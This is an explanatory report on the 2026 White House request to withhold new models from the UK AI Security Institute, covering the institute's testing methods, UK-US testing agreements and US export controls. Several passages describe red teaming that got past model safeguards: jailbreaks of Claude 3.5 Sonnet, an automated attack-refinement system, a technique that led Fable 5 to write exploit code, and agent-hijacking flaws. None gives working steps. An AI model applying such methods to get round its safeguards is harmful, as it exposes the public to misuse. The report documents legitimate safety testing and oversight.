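# The White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, September 2026

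## What is the UK AI Security Institute, and how does it test a model before release?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before their public release. Safeguards are the filters and training that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI later regained access. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's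 report and the Telegraph's 11 October report of a reversal.

A request from Washington could shut out a British agency because AISI tests by invitation. The developers decide what it receives and when.

### Origins, money and place in government

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating faster than they had expected, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. That November he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for a state laboratory on the grounds that companies test their own models to no common standard and that only governments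 can run tests that draw on very sensitive knowledge about national security. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note at the top of its October 2024 essay on its methods, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The AI Security Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The institute gives its budget as £66 million a financial year. The Star reports £360 million in government backing, presumably a total over several years. It also reports that the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year.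 At The Star's exchange rate, the British institute's £66 million is $88 million, nearly nine times as much.

AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet, since the summer of 2026, though press reports disagree about which department it belongs to. On 22 July the government announced that it was breaking up the science department, and its *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office. On 9 September, Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) still called AISI a directorate of the science department, although it quoted the Cabinet Office speaking for AISI. AISI's website still named the science department in its footer as late as 30 November, beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

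The institute's leadership was also new when the request came. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), replacing an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Nate Burnikell joined at the same time as chief strategy officer. De Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* profile. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, the government announced that Jade Leung would step back as AISI's chief technology officer at the end of the month and become its vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason.

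### From agreement to published result

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. The fullest public description of its procedure therefore dates from 2024, and parts of the procedure have probably changed since then.

AISI cannot examine every release, so it first picks the models most likely to have harmful capabilities. It judges this partly by the computing power used in training and partly by how widely the developer plans to offer the model. In practice, it has chosen frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability when they come out. The developer then has to agree to the test. DSIT reported access agreements with the major frontier developers, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them.

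Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards off or weakened to measure what it can do, and a version with them on to measure the safeguards. If a model with every filter running refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. AISI sometimes removes protections itself. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that AISI had disabled the provider's cyber safeguards in the July 2026 cyber test that led to an incident involving real outside systems. The version a developer hands over may also be unfinished. In November 2025, AISI published results from a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

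The tests cover several kinds of danger:

- cyber misuse, or how far a model can help with attacks on computer systems
- chemical and biological misuse, or how far it can help someone make a weapon
- safeguards, or how much effort it takes to get past the protections
- alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend.

AISI also studies whether models can act autonomously in ways that escape human control, and how they might influence people's views.

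The method that uses the fewest resources is to ask the model a long list of questions. A second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by subject experts, and AISI calibrates these graders against human scores. For tasks that take many steps, AISI connects the model to tools and lets it work as an agent. In a common format, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes scoring automatic. Longer exercises simulate a whole attack. One of them, a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, The Star reported, and recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much quicker.

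Two further methods depend on people and cost more. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. This comes closest to measuring what a government cares about, whether the model makes an attacker more dangerous, but it is slow and AISI cannot do it for every subject.

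AISI sorted its tests into three tiers to fit this work into the weeks before a launch. A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the tests in the next.

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
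| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

In 2024 AISI called this scheme a pilot and an ideal it was working towards, so the times are only a guide. The delivery date matters because, on these times, a model that reaches AISI a fortnight before launch gets the automated tests and perhaps some manual work. The deeper examination, which AISI reserves for the most worrying models, would not finish before release.

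AISI gives its findings to the developer first. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and it takes no responsibility for the decision to release a model. Findings also reach national security agencies and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

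AISI said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related material, and The Star reported that it keeps much of its research private. It does publish some evaluations soon after a launch. In April 2026, AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, six days after the company announced it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had received the model for safety testing.

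AISI has said from the start that it does not aim to declare any system safe, because the science is too young to support such a verdict. One reason is that testers can miss abilities that a determined user would find. In 2024 AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the full extent of what a model can do. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore strong evidence that a model has the ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

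### Anthropic's filters, 2025

The best public account of this testing is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025. It covers Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Over the previous year, testers from AISI and CAISI had examined several versions of the filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before Anthropic released those models.

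The testers had far more access than a customer gets. Anthropic gave them prototypes of safeguards not yet in use. It also gave them models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They received documents on how the safeguards fitted together, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on what the filters should block. They could see the scores that the filters assigned, so they knew at once whether an attempt was getting closer to working. At critical times the two sides were in touch every day.

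The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Some inputs got prohibited material past the early filters, and Anthropic patched those gaps. Others disguised harmful requests to avoid detection, so the company improved its detection methods. One attack worked so broadly that Anthropic judged a patch insufficient and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The testers also built an automated system that improved a mediocre attack step by step until it was effective. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it wrote about the work.

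This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how many weaknesses the testers found or how much harder the filters became to beat. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither account separates the British testers' findings from the Americans', so the example doesn't show how much would have been lost if CAISI had worked alone.

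Testing after release can still find problems, as it did here, but Ticong points out that it comes too late to change the safeguards before launch. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that its testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they had examined. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

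### Access without legal force

AISI called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". The institute is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company share a model, so a developer can decline or postpone a test without breaking any British law on testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give the institute that power.

People in Britain were debating this voluntary arrangement before the White House intervened. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the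 voluntary system in August but did not rule out a law. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models under that system and had received the depth of access that Anthropic described. It is unclear whether companies would have been as open with a body that could punish them, but AISI had no right to a model that a developer wanted to withhold.

### The American bodies, and Fable and Mythos

CAISI is the closest US equivalent to AISI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, as Lawfare explains. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Developers also give it access voluntarily. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements,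 so CAISI now had one with every major American frontier developer, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Politico named it as the source of the request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request reportedly came from a policy office close to the President, not from the American testers who had worked alongside AISI.

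Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable is on general sale and has strict safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards so that specialists can do legitimate cybersecurity and biology work that Fable would block, and Anthropic offers it only through trusted access programmes, which vet organisations before admitting them. Anthropic released version 5.1 of both at the start of September 2026, and at first gave only American organisations access to Mythos 5.1. A tester who has only the public Fable 5.1 is still examining the same underlying model, but with the stricter safeguards in place.

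## What had Britain and the United States agreed about testing models together?

The two governments signed two agreements that covered how their testing institutes would work together, one in April 2024 and one in September 2025. As published, neither gave Britain a right to see a model before its release or set the order in which the two countries would test. AISI got its early access from the developers.

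### The 2024 memorandum

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Governments use such memoranda to write down what they plan to do together, usually without the legal force of a treaty. The next day the British government published a summary of the memorandum's "key elements", the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). According to the summary, the two institutes "intend to":

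- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model"
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their work, within national law and their contracts.

These commitments were modest. The institutes would only explore staff exchanges, and they planned a single joint test, of a model the public could already use. The limit on sharing information probably mattered more in practice, because the institutes' agreements with developers presumably restrict what a tester may pass on, even to an ally.

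The summary doesn't mention access to unreleased models or which institute would test first. It also doesn't say whether the memorandum was binding, though governments usually write "intend to" when they do not mean to bind themselves. The full text may contain more.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes were sharing results before they tested a model together. In June 2024 AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its results to the American institute, as Anthropic reported in its model card. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and suggests that AISI received only shallow access, because the card mentioned nothing deeper.

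The American institute did not sign an access agreement with Anthropic until that August, when it also signed one with OpenAI. Both agreements gave it access to new models before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that the American institute also planned to work with AISI on feedback to the two companies.

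The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both tests went further than the memorandum had planned, because the institutes had access to the models before the public did. They gave each developer the findings before the model's release and published them within a month of it.

The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent agency. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, wrote that each ran its own tests and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Staff tried out early versions of the tests on a practice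 set of tasks, fixed problems with the prompts and test environments, and then ran the full set.

The two institutes mostly covered the same subjects with different tasks. The published American tests used public question sets and challenges. AISI also used some public tasks, but most of its cyber challenges were privately developed. Private tasks are useful because they and their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

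The table gives the main scores, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
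| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

For the machine-learning scores, 100% is the greatest improvement humans had achieved. The other scores are the share of tasks the model completed.

In cybersecurity tests of o1, the American institute found that it did better than every comparison model, while AISI found that it did worse than the best one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* attributes the American result partly to three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. With only 40 challenges, each was worth 2.5 percentage points, and NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools, which the testers had to work around. Even so, the two results together gave a different impression of the model than either would have given alone.

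AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, so only the American institute published results in that area. It found that Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most kinds of research question, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had access to bioinformatics software.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the model's protections in most cases. AISI added its own jailbreaks and could also routinely get past the protections.

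The American institute could also call on other parts of its government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with its cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

### Joint and parallel work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the published work with Anthropic and OpenAI shifted from single tests before a launch to longer projects on safeguards. Both institutes worked on Anthropic's jailbreak filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a different project for each institute. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports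 of weaknesses. CAISI examined whether an attacker could take control of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI described these as two collaborations, one with each institute. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's research and evaluations at both companies as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". The UK institute also called the work a successful collaboration with CAISI. The public accounts don't explain how closely the two teams coordinated at OpenAI.

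The institutes were still testing together in the summer of 2026. Around July, the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models. The White House made its request only about two months later, so the request did not follow a known break between the institutes. But the Kimi test is weak evidence about access to American models, since no American developer had to supply the model.

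### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed their second agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the Prime Minister's country house, during President Trump's state visit. Both had by then removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The deal covered AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

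The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the full text of which is public, mentions the two institutes in the last item of a list of AI projects that also includes scientific research, space and exports. The governments intended to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by working towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards, "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", and exchanging talent.

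The plan for staff exchanges was slightly firmer than in the 2024 summary, which said only that the institutes intended to explore them. But the text on the institutes no longer mentioned joint tests or information sharing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" seems the more accurate verb, since standards and measurement now came first.

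The deal came closest to early access in its phrase about understanding the most advanced capabilities. Testing a model before release is an obvious way to do that, and withholding new models from AISI is hard to reconcile with that aim. But the phrase sets no date by which either institute should see a model, and CAISI could help AISI understand a model by telling it what American testers had found. The governments also ruled out legal claims by writing that the deal did not create "any legally binding obligations".

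They added that nothing in the deal should "alter or affect any existing agreements" between them. If the 2024 memorandum was still in effect, the new deal left its plans for joint testing and information sharing in place.

### Suspension and partial revival

Under its third section, the technology deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement between the two countries. The same section lets either government withdraw by written notice. If the two governments cannot agree on an end date, withdrawal takes effect after 180 days.

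The United States suspended the deal within three months. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, announced the suspension on 16 December 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). He cited the third section and said he hoped to resume work, which suggests that the United States was relying on the link to trade rather than withdrawing altogether. American officials had become frustrated with Britain's digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods, according to Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). Neither report lists AI testing among the grievances.

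Members of Parliament and peers then asked what remained of the deal, and one asked how the suspension affected work on AI. Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd's answer for the government on 2 January 2026. She looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership" and gave examples from quantum research and fusion, but did not mention AISI. Twelve days later Narayan, the AI minister, described the deal as "a political and policy-level understanding" with no binding obligations, in an answer also published by Parallel Parliament.

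Talks restarted in February, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites. That month Narayan wrote that the two sides were discussing how to run the deal's joint projects and when to deliver them, as Parallel Parliament records. The deal had also provided for a working group of ministers to be set up within six months of its taking effect. When an MP asked in May what progress had been made on this, the government replied on 5 June that "ministerial-level discussions" were continuing but did not mention the group, according to the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

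In September 2026 the deal was therefore under negotiation, and neither government had announced that it was fully back in operation. At the end of October, Kirkwood called the revival "partial". Efforts to agree on online safety rules and on Britain's Digital Services Tax had stalled. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, and falls heavily on American firms. Reports in August suggested Andy Burnham's government was willing to discuss the tax.

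Britain and the United States continued to cooperate on AI in other areas despite the dispute. On 23 September, the day before Politico reported the request, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) described a new partnership between the two countries' defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems. It brought together a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office, so it was separate from the work of AISI and CAISI.

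### Who tested first in practice

No rule set the order of testing, so it varied. AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the Americans. A few months later, both institutes tested the upgraded version before its release. In 2025, AISI started work on OpenAI's biological safeguards two months before CAISI started work on ChatGPT Agent. None of these projects required the British to wait for the American government to finish, the order the White House reportedly asked for in 2026.

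British ministers said that AISI had early access to models, but did not claim a right to it, or a right to go first. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). In a debate a month later, a minister said that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

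Each institute had its own agreements with the companies, and Anthropic referred to its "respective agreements" with the two bodies. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The White House could therefore ask a developer to withhold a model from AISI without breaking any published term between the two governments. The 2024 memorandum left CAISI free to share its own findings with AISI in the meantime, as far as American law and CAISI's contracts with the developers allowed.

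## How did the White House come to decide who sees new models first?

The Trump administration began by removing AI safety rules. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Weeks later, in a speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that the countries that built AI would come out ahead. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to cause panic in the spring of 2026. Between April and August that year, the administration gained a say over who could use the most capable American models and when, mostly by asking companies rather than making rules.

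### Alarm over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It feared that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the model had already found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". Some were decades old. The companies would use Mythos to find and repair such flaws first, in a scheme called Project Glasswing.

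Anthropic and the administration were on poor terms. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its software without conditions. On 17 April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met officials at the White House, which called the meeting "productive and constructive". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos at the time.

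Less than two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The plan would have added about 70 organisations and more than doubled the number of users. One objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all. The company replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic was therefore discussing its list of partners with the White House a month before any executive order on the subject.

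### CAISI's agreements and the draft order

CAISI, the American testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government can take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST's announcement did not mention AISI or any other foreign tester.

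The announcement described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, but CAISI's position was less secure than that suggests. Its new director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days. One anonymous source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that soon after the announcement was posted, CAISI was told to take it down while the White House worked out its executive order. The announcement is on NIST's website, so any removal was temporary.

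By then, the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for the order. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without having the power to block them. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that the draft sought access 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry figures. He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

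### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 instructed federal agencies to set up a process for developers to show the government certain models early. The order did not oblige developers to do anything. Its full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the most important definition to officials.

The process applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold that officials set through classified benchmarking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models qualify. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, the order is much narrower than AISI's testing.

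Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do the design work. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (who heads ONCD), the President's science adviser and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of NIST, but the order does not name it. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore."

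Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model was covered and then give the government access to it. They could also choose together the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. Government access would last for up to 30 days, ending when the developer planned to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often described this as 30 days before public release, which would come later.

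Trump's order neither defines a trusted partner nor mentions allied governments. It would cover AISI only if AISI counted as a trusted partner, in which case AISI would receive a covered model only after the US government did. That is close to what the White House reportedly asked for in September. The order's stated reasons for early access are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, so its drafters probably had companies in mind.

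The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This promise covered only that section, and another section preserved the powers that agencies already had by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The US government and AISI had both tested Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and Anthropic said at the launch that it was deploying Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government". At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement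 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain sensitive goods or technology abroad. American rules can also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". A directive about exports could therefore apply to people in California.

The government did not publish the directive, but a US official confirmed it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies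 about particular customers, but Just Security called the breadth of this directive unprecedented.

The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter contained no specifics to weigh against it.

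The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The directive's wording also covered British testers at AISI, but Anthropic did not say whether the institute lost access.

US organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some of them. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again started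 with American organisations.

Anthropic made concessions before the controls ended. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised the US government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and offered staff and computing power to help with testing. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

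It is unclear why Commerce acted against Anthropic alone. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was targeting the company because of its dispute with the Pentagon. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the government made a public example of Anthropic to show what it could do. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which suggests that it was also worried about the models themselves.

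### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On 25 June, with the controls on Anthropic still in place, news broke that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A single anonymous source told Axios that the request came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and ONCD, the office that Politico also named in September.

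A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the day before. He wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and that the government knew who was taking part. Altman had told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in Gold's CNN article *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but could not say how officials reached their decisions. They planned to add more customers the following week,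 including some international partners, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The request was therefore looser than the Anthropic directive, which had shut out all foreigners.

OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

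The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Axios' source said OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. Still, OpenAI had more reason to go along with the request after 12 June. The executive order's voluntary framework did not yet exist, and Gold reported that companies were unsure which agency was in charge, since the White House had approached OpenAI while Commerce had acted against Anthropic.

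### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had called for in the June order. It collects reports of flaws from companies and agencies, ranks them and coordinates the repairs. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (The White House, 2026) does not cover who may use new AI models.

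CNBC reported a larger White House role the same week. Two people told CNBC that the government would now have to approve Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's partners in a similar scheme called Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Only one person said that Gold Eagle itself would give the White House this control, as Quartz (2026) also noted. This claim is weaker than the rest of the report because the June order dealt with the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections.

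A White House official replied to CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". The report was about the choice of early partners rather than releases, so this did not quite answer it. The June order explicitly provided for the government to help select those partners. It is still disputed whether a company could keep a partner that officials had rejected, and after the events of June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had much incentive to test this.

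Sacks was among the critics. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

### A review for closed models only

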